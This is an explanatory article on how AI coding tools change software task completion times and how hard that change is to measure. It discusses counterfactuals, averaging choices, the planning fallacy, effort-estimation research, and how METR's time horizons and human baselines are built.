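# How AI changes the time software tasks take, and how well developers can estimate it

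## What a time saving is and why it cannot be observed directly

AI coding tools are programs that write, change or explain software when a developer asks. One reason to use them is to save time, and since 2023 researchers have tried to measure how much they save. The estimates differ widely, even on whether the tools save time or add to it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which developers believed that AI had cut their task times by 20%, although the tasks had taken 19% longer. The tools of early 2025 were much weaker than those of December 2026, so any such estimate should be given with its date.

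The disagreement comes partly from differences in tools, people and tasks, and partly from the nature of a time saving. A time saving is the difference between how long a task took and how long it would have taken under other conditions, and nobody can record how long it would have taken.

### The work and the tools

Most of the studies concern work on a repository, the shared collection of code that makes up a software project. The work usually starts from an issue, a written description of a bug to fix or a feature to add. A developer changes the code and submits the change as a pull request, a proposal to alter the repository. Another developer reviews the proposal by reading and testing it, and may ask for corrections. Then someone merges the change into the repository and closes the issue. Becker and colleagues give an example from pandas, a popular Python library. Its correlation function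 sometimes returned values above 1, which is impossible for a correlation. A contributor's pull request forced the values into the range from −1 to 1, and the reviewer asked whether other functions needed the same fix.

Completion time here means the working time a person spends on a task from start to finish, including fixes after review where a study counts them. *The CESAW dataset* (2021), a discussion of records from software projects, distinguishes this working time from working time plus interruptions, and from the elapsed time between a task's start and end, which may include periods when nobody worked on it. These measures used to be easier to treat as one. Now a developer who starts an AI system on a job at ten, sits in a meeting and reads the result at noon has two hours of elapsed time and perhaps fifteen minutes of work.

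AI help comes in three main forms. Autocomplete proposes the next few words or lines as the developer types. For example, after the opening line of a function named "add_two_numbers", it will offer the line that returns the sum. In a chat, the developer describes a problem in ordinary language and gets back code or an explanation. A coding agent does more of the job itself. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes an agent that reads the repository, edits files, runs the tests and repeats these steps until the task is complete or it needs a person.

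*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) reports that by late 2026 agents also open pull requests in the background, and developers check fewer individual steps. One developer in the *Vibe Coding* review describes running about a hundred agents at once on a single codebase. When tasks overlap like this, it is hard to say how long any one of them took.

### The missing half of the comparison

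The time AI saves on fixing a bug is the difference between how long the fix would take without AI and how long it would take with it. The developer fixes the bug only once, with or without AI, so we can observe only one of the two times. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, used the name "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference" for the fact that nobody can observe both outcomes on the same unit, and therefore nobody can observe the effect.

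Doing a task twice, once by hand and once with AI, does not reliably show the time saved, because the developer learns from the first attempt. Repetition works in Holland's example of a light switch, where one can flick it on, flick it off and compare the results. That comparison assumes that the lamp responds the same way whenever someone flicks the switch, and that the first flick does not affect the second. A bug fix breaks the second assumption. A developer who fixed the bug by hand on Monday knows on Tuesday where it is and what the fix looks like, so Tuesday's time with AI mostly reflects what they learned on Monday. Reversing the order gives the advantage to the attempt by hand instead.

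Another way around this problem is to find two tasks so alike that one can stand in for the other. Laboratory scientists do this with carefully prepared samples, but two bugs in a large program are rarely that similar. Two developers working on the same bug also differ in skill and in how well they know the code.

What remains is to give up on the single task and ask about an average. Holland's argument is short. The average of the differences over many tasks equals the difference of two averages:

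$$E[T_{\text{AI}} - T_{\text{no AI}}] = E[T_{\text{AI}}] - E[T_{\text{no AI}}]$$

Here *T* is completion time and *E* is the average over all the tasks. The left side contains pairs of times that nobody can observe together. The right side contains only two averages, which can come from different tasks. But the tasks done with AI have to resemble those done without it. If a developer uses AI for ten-minute tasks and does two-hour tasks by hand, the tasks done with AI will look 92% shorter even if AI saves no time. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the people or tasks in one group differ from those outside it. Assigning AI to tasks at random removes the link between the kind of task and the use of AI, apart from chance differences, which tend to shrink as the number of tasks grows.

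The answer, however, holds only on average. If AI halves the time some tasks take and doubles it for others, the average effect may not match the effect on any of them, and Holland warns that it may then be irrelevant to the particular case someone cares about.

In practice researchers fill in the missing time in four ways:

- A forecast is an estimate, made before the work starts, of how long a task will take or how much AI will change that.
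- A recollection is a developer's estimate of AI's effect on the time, made after the work is done.
- A randomised trial lets chance decide which tasks or people get AI and compares the averages of the two groups.
- A model judge is an AI model that estimates how long a piece of work would have taken a person.

A developer forecasting a time saving has to guess how long the task will take both with and without AI, while one recalling a saving has experienced one of those times. Only the trial measures both, but on different tasks.

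### Percentages and factors

Two ways of writing the result are common, and confusing them can turn a modest effect into a large one. The change in time is the one Becker and colleagues use:

$$\text{change in time} = \frac{\text{time with AI}}{\text{time without AI}} - 1$$

The speedup factor is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. A factor of 2x means the task takes half as long with AI, and a factor below 1x means it takes longer.

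| Change in time | Speedup factor | A 60-minute task takes |
|---|---|---|
| −80% | 5x | 12 minutes |
| −50% | 2x | 30 minutes |
| −24% | 1.32x | 46 minutes |
| −20% | 1.25x | 48 minutes |
| +19% | 0.84x | 71 minutes |
| +100% | 0.5x | 120 minutes |

When savings are already large, a small further saving raises the speedup factor a lot. If a task originally took an hour, going from 80% less time to 90% less saves only six more minutes but doubles the factor from 5x to 10x.

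"20% faster" can mean that a task takes 20% less time, so a one-hour task takes 48 minutes, or that the rate of work is 20% higher, so it takes 50. Becker and colleagues use "speedup" in the first sense and admit in a footnote that this is a mild abuse of language, since the word properly refers to a rate. METR's (2026) note on how AI changes people's choice of tasks uses the second sense, describing a reduction from eight hours of work to six as a 33% gain, although the time fell by 25%. METR's (2026) survey report from the same month also uses the second sense, giving the gain that developers perceived in the early-2025 trial as about 32%, which is equivalent to 24% less time. The difference is small for gains of this size, but a one-hour task done "80% faster" would take 12 minutes in the first sense and 33 in the second.

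For the same tasks, AI can appear to slow people down or speed them up depending on which measure is averaged. Suppose AI halves the time of one task and doubles the time of another. The average change in time is +25% (the mean of −50% and +100%), which suggests a slowdown, but the average speedup factor is 1.25x (the mean of 2 and 0.5), which suggests a speedup. Becker and colleagues faced a similar problem when they asked outside experts to predict the ratio of time without AI to time with AI, then reported the inverse ratio. They caution that an expert's best guess at one ratio may not be the reciprocal of that expert's best guess at the other.

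### Long tasks and logarithms

Another difficulty is that a few tasks take a very long time. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018), in *Time Predictions*, conclude that nearly all distributions of time use are right-skewed, meaning most values are close together at the low end, with a long tail of high values. A task cannot take less than zero time, but there is hardly any limit to how long it can take.

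They also point to a less obvious cause, using the example of a runner on a windy track. The headwind on one straight adds more time than the tailwind on the other saves, because the runner spends longer in the headwind. A runner who covers 100 metres at 4 metres a second against the wind and 100 metres at 6 with it takes about 42 seconds, compared with 40 at a steady 5. Something similar happens in projects, because a delay leaves more time for other things to go wrong.

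In real data, a few completion times can be much longer than the rest. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), an experiment on how easily developers can extend code written with AI help, most of the 72 completion times for one task were under five hours. The longest was 13 hours, from a developer who had treated the exercise like a paid job.

Because task times have a long tail, a project can exceed its predicted total even when more of its tasks run under than over. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe an IT project with 443 tasks, of which 215 took less time than predicted and 196 took more. The whole project took 3,130 hours, 15% more than the predicted 2,723. A 30-hour task that takes ten times as long as planned adds 270 hours, while one that takes a tenth of the planned time saves only 27.

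The same thing can happen to a comparison of work with and without AI. The table below shows both times for five invented tasks, though no real study could measure both for the same task. AI halves the time for four of the tasks, and on the fifth the developer spends most of a day following a bad suggestion.

| Task | Without AI (minutes) | With AI (minutes) | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | −50% |
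| B | 40 | 20 | −50% |
| C | 60 | 30 | −50% |
| D | 80 | 40 | −50% |
| E | 100 | 400 | +300% |
| Arithmetic mean | 60 | 100 | +67% |
| Median | 60 | 30 | −50% |
| Geometric mean | 52 | 39 | −24% |

Task E almost entirely determines the arithmetic mean, the ordinary average. Without E, the mean would show a fall of 50%. The median, the middle value when the times are sorted, is 30 minutes whether E takes 400 minutes or 4,000.

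The geometric mean lies in between and is calculated with logarithms. A logarithm turns multiplying into adding, so halving a time subtracts the same amount (0.69, in natural logarithms) whether the task took 20 minutes or 20 hours. Quadrupling a time adds exactly twice that amount (1.39), so Task E cancels two of the four halvings. Spreading the other two over five tasks gives an average change of −0.28 in the logarithm, which converts back to a ratio of 0.76, or 24% less time. A doubling and a halving also cancel on this scale, which removes the contradiction between the two averages.

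For these reasons, many studies use logarithms or summaries that a single task cannot dominate. Becker and colleagues fit their statistical model to the logarithm of completion time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains that in METR's set of benchmark tasks, a task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it successfully. Limiting the influence of any single task helps when a trial has few tasks, because chance decides whether a task like task E is assigned to the group with AI or the group without.

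The geometric mean doesn't show the change in total hours, though. The developer in the example worked 500 minutes instead of 300, and whoever pays for those hours will care about the total. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen stress that only arithmetic means add up to totals. A result from logarithms matches the change in average hours only if times scatter around their expected values in the same way with AI and without it. Becker and colleagues state an assumption of this kind when they convert their estimate back into a percentage. If AI makes rare, extreme overruns more common, the geometric mean will make AI look better than the total hours do.

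### Time, output and value

Three quantities often go by the one name of productivity:

- Time per task is how long a given piece of work takes, and the change in time and the speedup factor both describe it.
- Amount of output is how many tasks, pull requests or lines of code a person finishes in a given period, a count that can also rise because someone has split the same work into smaller pieces.
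- Value gain is how much more useful work a person delivers with AI, which can be small even when the time saving is large, as when a researcher quickly builds an interactive display of data that the project hardly needed (METR's example).

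## Estimating how long a task takes without AI

Calculating how much time AI saves requires a figure for how long the work would have taken without it. Developers were estimating how long work would take well before AI tools existed, for budgets, schedules and bids, and researchers have compared many of those estimates with the hours actually spent. People usually allow too little time for large projects, and when they predict the date they will finish. For short tasks they often don't, which matters here because many timed studies of AI tools use tasks of a few hours or less.

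### The planning fallacy

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) introduced the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to underestimate how long a project will take even when they know that their earlier projects ran late. Kahneman and Tversky attribute this to the information people consider. People can think through a task's steps and what might go wrong with each, which is now usually called the inside view, or they can consider how long similar tasks took, which is the outside view.

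Most people take the inside view, which tends to produce low estimates because a plan stays on schedule only if nothing goes wrong. Each possible problem may be unlikely, but there are many of them. If ten independent problems could each delay a job, and each has a 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening is about 65%. The outside view accounts for such delays without listing them, because they are already included in the times of past projects.

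That paper contains little data on durations. Seventeen years later, Buehler, Griffin and Ross tested the idea on university students in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994). In their first study, they telephoned 37 students who were finishing an honours thesis and asked when they would submit it. The course coordinator then recorded the actual submission dates. The other studies used ordinary coursework, chores such as fixing a bicycle, and a computer tutorial that logged when each student completed it.

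| Task | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by the predicted date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% |
| Coursework | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37.1% |
| Chores and other private tasks | 5.0 | 9.2 | 42.5% |
| Coursework, thinking aloud | 6.0 | 7.1 | 43.6% |
| Computer tutorial | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29.3% |

The thesis students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it could. Even these predictions, which averaged 48.6 days, were a week too short on average, and about half the students finished later than their own worst-case date. When students thought aloud while predicting, 71% of their thoughts were plans for getting the work done and only 7% were about past experience.

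Reminding students of the past did little by itself to correct their predictions. For the tutorial, Buehler and colleagues randomly assigned students to three groups. One group first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished such work. They predicted 5.3 days and took 6.3. A second group also described how they might come to finish this tutorial at their usual time. They predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0. The bias disappeared in this group because some students now guessed too late, which balanced those who guessed too early. The typical student's prediction was still off by 1.9 days, compared with 1.8 in the group that got neither instruction.

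These results all concern finishing dates, so they show less about how well people estimate working time. The tutorial took about an hour to do. The other six days or so passed before students started it, and a deadline affects that delay more than the difficulty of the work does. In the coursework study, finishing dates correlated strongly with deadlines (0.82) but only weakly with predictions (0.23). A developer who promises a fix by Thursday and delivers it on Monday may still have estimated correctly that it would take three hours of work.

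### How far software estimates miss

The better evidence on working hours comes from research on software effort estimation, much of it by Magne Jørgensen and colleagues in Norway. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen reviewed estimates across many kinds of work and found that they were typically 20–30% too high or too low. They found no general tendency towards optimism, even in software. Estimates for small software tasks were, on average, about right or somewhat too high. The median overrun for projects of at least 100 working hours was about 20%.

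The spread is much wider than those figures suggest. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen cite a study of 4,000 software projects that found a median overrun of around 0% but a mean overrun of 107%, because some of the overruns were very large.

### Where the errors come from

People tend to assume a task will go smoothly when they estimate how long it will take. In one experiment, participants estimated a task and then estimated it again on the assumption that nothing unexpected would happen. A quarter gave the same figure twice, and most of the others hardly changed theirs. When software professionals had to estimate the ideal time before the likely time, their estimates of the likely time rose by 30%. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen judge that this made the estimates more realistic in that setting.

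Anchoring is the pull of a figure that someone has already heard. Jørgensen and a colleague asked software professionals to estimate the same job after hearing different things about the client's expectations:

| What the client expected | Median estimate (hours) |
|---|---|
| No figure given | 160 |
| 800 hours | 300 |
| 40 hours | 100 |
| 4 hours | 60 |

Everyone was told to ignore the client's figure, but four hours, which was absurdly low for this job, still lowered estimates more than 40 hours did. An estimator's own previous answer can also influence the next one. In another experiment, the median estimate for a medium-sized task was 195 hours when people had just estimated a large task and 95 hours when they had just estimated a small one.

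Some estimates are low because people leave out parts of the work. In one study, participants estimated how long it would take to format a document to match a printed copy. Their average estimate was eight and a half minutes, but it rose to about 13 minutes when the researchers mentioned components such as italics and special characters. In software, the missing parts might be tests, documentation or the changes a reviewer asks for.

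Time estimates given as ranges are usually too narrow. In a study of programming tasks, students gave ranges meant to contain the actual time in 98% of cases, but only 57% did. Kahneman and Tversky report the same pattern for quantities such as populations and distances between cities, where ranges meant to miss 2% of the time typically missed more than 25% of the time. They suggest this happens partly because people start from a best guess and don't move far enough away from it.

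The last reported bias, that people overestimate small tasks and underestimate large ones, comes partly from how researchers measure task size. Suppose ten developers each do the same job, and each estimates 100 hours. Some have bad luck and take 130, while others take 80. If a researcher sorts these jobs by the time they took, the "large" ones all overran and the "small" ones all came in early, though the job was identical. Sorting by estimated time produces the opposite pattern when the estimates vary by chance. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen compared 13 studies and found the expected difference. All seven that measured size by actual time or cost found that people underestimated larger tasks more, while those that measured it by the estimate or budget found little or no such effect.

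Experiments can avoid the problem by fixing the size in advance, but some of the bias remains. In one experiment, people watched a circle on a screen for between 494 and 847 milliseconds and then reproduced the interval with a key. They made the long intervals too short and the short ones too long. A week later the range ran from 847 to 1,200 milliseconds, and the same people now made the 847-millisecond interval too long. Their judgements moved towards the middle of the range they had been seeing. A two-month software project is very different from these intervals, but developers who estimate a list of tasks may well do something similar, overestimating the shortest and underestimating the longest.

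### When an overrun is not a bad estimate

A task can overrun its recorded estimate for several reasons even when nobody misjudged the work. One is that the estimate may not have been a prediction of the likely time. When researchers asked developers what they had meant by an estimate they had just given, 37% said the time needed if no problems came up. Another 27% meant the most likely time, 9% a time they were very likely to keep to, and 5% a time they had an even chance of keeping to. The remaining 22% didn't know.

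The work may also change after the estimate. The first budget for the 1994 Winter Olympics in Lillehammer was about €100 million and the Games cost close to €1 billion, but the organisers added new items after submitting their application. Software teams often cut features or quality to fit the estimate, which makes the estimate look more accurate than it was.

Selection produces overruns even when estimates are right on average. If ten firms bid for a job and the client prefers a low price, the winner is likely to be one that guessed low, and it may be one that knew little about the job. When 35 software companies bid for the same project, the 17 that had taken part in a preliminary study of it asked for 70% more, on average, than the rest. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen calculate that in some typical contests among five to ten software firms, adding about 15% to an estimate would offset the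 effect of selection. That is not far below the 20% median overrun on larger projects, so selection could explain much of the overrun on work won by bidding. Similar selection happens inside a company, since a manager is more likely to approve a job that looks cheap.

Finally, estimates affect how people work. One company paid project leaders a bonus for accurate estimates, and accuracy improved greatly the next year because the leaders raised their estimates until they were almost sure of meeting them. They spent the spare time on extra testing, training and documentation. Productivity fell, and the company dropped the bonus. A study of software teams found that productivity rose when clients negotiated the planned time down by up to 20%, but fell when they pushed for larger cuts. In an experiment, programmers made more errors when they were given an estimate 40% below what their earlier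 work suggested.

### Three kinds of accuracy

Whether an estimate is good enough depends on its use. Someone choosing which bug to fix first needs the tasks in the right order from short to long, which is accuracy of ranking. Someone setting a budget needs the average to be right, which is accuracy of level. Someone measuring the effect of AI needs the change between two conditions to be right, which is accuracy of difference. A person can be very good at ranking and poor at the other two, as in these six invented tasks, with times in minutes:

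| Task | Estimate without AI | Actual without AI | Estimate with AI | Actual with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 15 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 30 | 60 |
| C | 50 | 90 | 40 | 110 |
| D | 90 | 120 | 65 | 150 |
| E | 110 | 190 | 80 | 230 |
| F | 170 | 240 | 130 | 310 |
| Total | 480 | 720 | 360 | 900 |

The developer correctly ranks the tasks by how long they take, both with and without AI. But the estimates are a third too low without AI and 60% too low with it, so the developer expects AI to cut the total time by 25% when it actually adds 25%.

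A high correlation between estimates and actual times would not reveal any of this, because multiplying every estimate in the table by ten would leave the correlation unchanged. The thesis students' predictions ranked the actual dates well, with a correlation of 0.77, but were about three weeks too early on average.

Estimates that are too low can still give the right percentage change, because an error that affects both conditions in the same proportion cancels out. If the estimates with AI had also been a third too low, they would have totalled 600 minutes. That is 25% more than the 480 minutes estimated without AI, which matches the actual increase. The planning fallacy alone therefore doesn't show whether developers' forecasts overstate the time AI saves. That depends on whether developers are more optimistic about working with AI than without it.

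The errors no longer cancel when only one of the two times is an estimate. Suppose the developer times the work with AI at 900 minutes and compares that with the estimate of 480 minutes without it. Because the estimate is too low, AI seems to add 88% to the time, when it really adds 25%. An estimate that is too high makes AI look better than it is. If a task takes 50 minutes with AI and would have taken 60 without it, a developer who guesses 75 for the time without AI will report a saving of 33%, when the real saving is 17%. This second error is a real possibility in studies that use short tasks, since people often overestimate how long small tasks take.

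### Correcting an estimate

The most direct remedy is to record estimates and actual times, then adjust new estimates for past errors. One software professional told Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen about estimating 60 hours for a job that felt like 40, because such first guesses were usually too low. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen knew of no study that had tested this habit. But the arithmetic is simple, and many teams already have the data because they put estimates on tickets in a tracker such as JIRA.

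Suppose a developer looks up ten similar past tasks, all done without AI, and divides the actual time for each by the estimated time. From smallest to largest, the ratios are 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.5, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.5. The developer first guesses that a new task will take 4 hours.

- The median ratio is 1.2, so the task has about an even chance of taking less than 4.8 hours.
- The mean ratio is 1.5, which gives 6 hours, the figure to use when adding up many tasks.
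- Eight of the ten ratios lie between 0.8 and 2.4, which gives a range of 3.2 to 9.6 hours.

If large tasks overrun more than small ones, total actual time divided by total estimated time is a better multiplier for a sum of estimates than the mean of the individual tasks' ratios. Either multiplier corrects only the overall level of the estimates. Multiplying every estimate by 1.5, for example, leaves the tasks in the same order, so it doesn't help a developer tell short tasks from long ones.

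Kahneman and Tversky proposed a different correction for that weakness. It moves the estimate towards the average of similar cases, and moves it further the worse the estimator is at ranking:

$$\text{corrected estimate} = \text{class average} + r \times (\text{first estimate} - \text{class average})$$

Here *r* is the correlation between past estimates and outcomes. Without records, one can approximate it by judging how often the developer would correctly pick the longer of two tasks, doubling that proportion and subtracting 1. Suppose similar tasks took 6 hours on average, and the developer expects this one to take 2 and would pick the longer task 80% of the time. Then *r* is about 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and the corrected estimate is 6 + 0.6 × (2 − 6) = 3.6 hours. Kahneman and Tversky suggested this method but had not tested it systematically.

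Past tasks help with estimating a new one only if they are typical. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a government organisation that based its estimate for a new project on an earlier project that had gone unusually well with an exceptionally skilled team. The new project had an ordinary team and overran badly. They advise using several past cases unless one is very close to the new task.

Estimating a task part by part is popular but doesn't reliably improve accuracy. In one experiment with small office jobs, estimates for a group of jobs as a whole were 2–5% too high, and separate estimates for each job added up to 9–10% too much. In a second experiment, estimates for the whole were 13–26% too low, and the separate estimates were only 0–8% too low. Splitting the work raised the estimates in both experiments, so it improved accuracy only in the second, where they had been too low. A study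 of software tasks found that splitting made estimates higher and less accurate. Checklists of easily forgotten work have had better results. Teams underestimated by an average of 10% on projects that used checklists and 38% on projects that did not, although teams that use checklists may also be more careful in other ways.

Estimating in a group can also help. In planning poker, team members write down their estimates separately, reveal them together, explain the highest and lowest, and estimate again. For one software team, this reduced the median error from 50% to 33%.

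Ranges improve when people can check them against what happened. Kahneman and Tversky cite studies in which the next day's temperature fell outside weather forecasters' ranges about as often as it should have. They attribute this to forecasters seeing similar conditions many times and learning the outcome the next day. The developer with the ten ratios could similarly check the range by counting how often new tasks fall outside it. If clearly more than two in ten do, the range is too narrow.

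Feedback on past tasks doesn't always improve estimates, because people may not use it. In one study, students solved a series of equally hard Sudoku puzzles and learned their actual time after each one, but many still predicted that they would solve the next at least as fast as their best so far. In another study, software developers were far too confident in the estimates for their own tasks, even when they could see their past errors. Other developers who were given the same records judged the uncertainty much more realistically. So a colleague with the list of past ratios may be better at setting the range, even when the developer doing the task is better at making the first guess.

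## Human task times in AI benchmarks

Researchers can pay skilled people to do a task without AI and time how long they take, instead of estimating it. This time is called a human baseline. Most human baselines come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI models. The baselines are mainly used to show how hard a task is for a model.

Benchmark results are usually given as the percentage of tasks a model solved. That percentage means little unless readers know how hard the tasks are, and it stops being informative once models solve nearly all of them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed measuring a model's time horizon instead, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The paper estimated a horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested in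 March 2025, and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The paper's chart spread quickly, and even *Against the METR graph*, a critique published by Transformer, lists Transformer among the publications that regularly cite it.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

The method has six steps:

1. Choose tasks whose results a program can score. The original 170 included 66 tiny ones of up to 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks that take people between a minute and about 30 hours. The other seven were machine learning research problems from a set called RE-Bench.
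2. Pay skilled people to do the tasks under a clock, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI.
3. Take the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length.
4. Run the model on each task several times, typically eight, and mark each attempt as a pass or a fail.
5. Fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of human time.
6. Read off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

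The curve has the formula

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}} = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *p* is the probability that the model succeeds, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the horizon and *β* sets how steeply *p* falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *t/h* is 1 and *p* is one half. METR chooses the *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It also gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so that twenty variants of one puzzle don't dominate the result.

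Suppose a model attempts five invented tasks eight times each:

| Human time | Successes out of 8 | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 8 | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 7 | 92% |
| 1 hour | 6 | 72% |
| 4 hours | 3 | 38% |
| 16 hours | 1 | 12% |

The best-fitting curve has a *β* of about 1.05 and a 50% horizon of about 2.5 hours, although none of the tasks takes 2.5 hours. Its 80% horizon is 40 minutes. Real models have a similar gap. In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was about 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

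Because one curve is fitted to all the tasks, results on easy tasks affect the horizon, and more successes on them can lower it. In a note on modelling choices, METR (2026) reanalysed the results of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, counting every failure on tasks under 15 minutes as a success. This lowered the model's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper and fell to 50% at a shorter task length.

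Human time is also an uneven measure of how difficult tasks are for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 METR tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Raising an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

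### How researchers time people

Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 baselines totaling 2,529 hours. The people they timed had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended a highly ranked university. For the HCAST tasks, METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating and excluded attempts that used forbidden AI tools. It paid bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other people on the same task.

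Kwa and colleagues report 286 successful baselines for the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, but their paper gives the total number of attempts as 454 in one place and 558 in another, so between 37% and 49% of attempts did not count. They dropped these attempts because some people lacked the expertise for the task, and others gave up for reasons that had little to do with its difficulty. The payment scheme encouraged giving up, because someone who was stuck could earn more by moving on to another task.

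Leaving out failed human attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose two people finish a task in 2 and 3 hours, and a third gives up after 6. The geometric mean of the two successes is about 2.4 hours. If the third person would have needed at least 6 hours, the mean for all three is at least 3.3 hours. The problem is worst for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises models' time horizons by 28–47%.

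Other features of the set-up make tasks look longer. In a sample of 50 recordings, people doing tasks of 5–15 minutes often spent a quarter to three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A developer fixing a familiar bug has much less of this to do.

METR recorded each RE-Bench task as eight hours long without measuring how long people take to complete it. It gave people eight hours to get the best score they could, and set the pass mark at the average score of those who worked for seven to nine hours. Participants were allowed to use AI tools, which may have raised the score a model needs to pass.

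### When the longest tasks have no measured time

As models improved, benchmarks needed longer tasks, which are expensive to time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, an update from January 2026, increased the set to 228 tasks and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only 5 of those 31 had measured baselines, compared with 6 of the original 14. The times for the other 26 were estimates, usually by a researcher who might consult an expert.

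METR checked such estimates against successful baselines on tasks that had both. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, as inferred from the baselines. A single person's measured time was more accurate, but still only within a factor of three in 80% of cases. If the errors are independent, averaging four people's times should give a result within a factor of about 1.6 in 80% of cases.

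If the errors in the estimates follow the bell-shaped distribution on a logarithmic scale that METR assumed, about half of the estimates are wrong by a factor of two or more. The five invented tasks show what an error of that size does when it affects only the two longest:

| Lengths of the two longest tasks | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 2 and 8 hours | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 4 and 16 hours (as before) | 2 hours 30 minutes |
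| 8 and 32 hours | 3 hours 50 minutes |

The horizon changes by a factor of about 1.5, because the three shorter tasks limit how far the curve moves. If all five lengths were wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, the horizon would also be wrong by a factor of exactly two.

The longest task-time estimates in METR's data are probably too high on average. Individual estimates can be too high or too low, but the highest ones tend to be overestimates. METR estimated in two ways how much this inflates models' time horizons. Capping task lengths at eight hours lowered recent models' horizons by 10–15%. METR also added artificial noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

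The horizon for Opus 4.6 was already very uncertain because the set had so few tasks that were too hard for the model. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally.

The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon, since an error that multiplies every task's length by the same amount leaves the doubling time unchanged. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. But a percentage error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. For instance, if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, it would underestimate both the length of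 those tasks and the growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

### Outside contractors and project maintainers

A person's time on a task depends heavily on how well they know the code. Kwa and colleagues tested this with real issues from one of METR's own repositories. They compared the times of the project's maintainers, who look after the code, with those of outside contractors:

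| Issue | Maintainer (minutes) | Contractor (minutes) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 81 | 16 |
| 8 | 20 | 113 | 5.7 |
| 9-2 | 5 | 69 | 14 |
| 11 | 5 | 93 | 19 |

The ratios of contractor time to maintainer time are rough because there is only one contractor time per issue, but they are much larger than any of the errors in estimating long tasks. Contractors often had to learn about tools the maintainers used every day. The contractor's version of issue 9-2 was slightly different, and the contractor's fix for issue 8 still needed changes before anyone could merge it.

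Models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, did about as well on these issues as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. Issue 11, which required simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes, but no model completed it in 30 attempts. Contractor time is therefore the better measure of a task's difficulty for a model, but a poor measure of how long the task would take the person who would normally do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelance contractor two hours.

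### The duration labels in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, an earlier benchmark that OpenAI published in August 2024, used estimated rather than measured task times. It contains 500 issues from 12 open-source Python repositories. Annotators estimated how long each issue would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code, choosing from four ranges: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four hours.

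Kwa and colleagues timed their own contractors on six of these tasks. The two labelled as taking one to four hours each took between two and three hours, within the labelled range. The four labelled as under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The sample is tiny, and the contractors had no such head start. Lacking one adds proportionally more time to a short fix than to a long one.

The labels still show how errors at one end of the scale can distort a trend. Weak models succeed mostly on short tasks, so if the labels for those tasks are too short, the weak models' horizons will be too. Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks but 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified. The stronger o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes on METR's tasks and 51 minutes on SWE-bench Verified. As a result, horizons for 2024 models appeared to double every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified,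 compared with every 104 days on METR's tasks.

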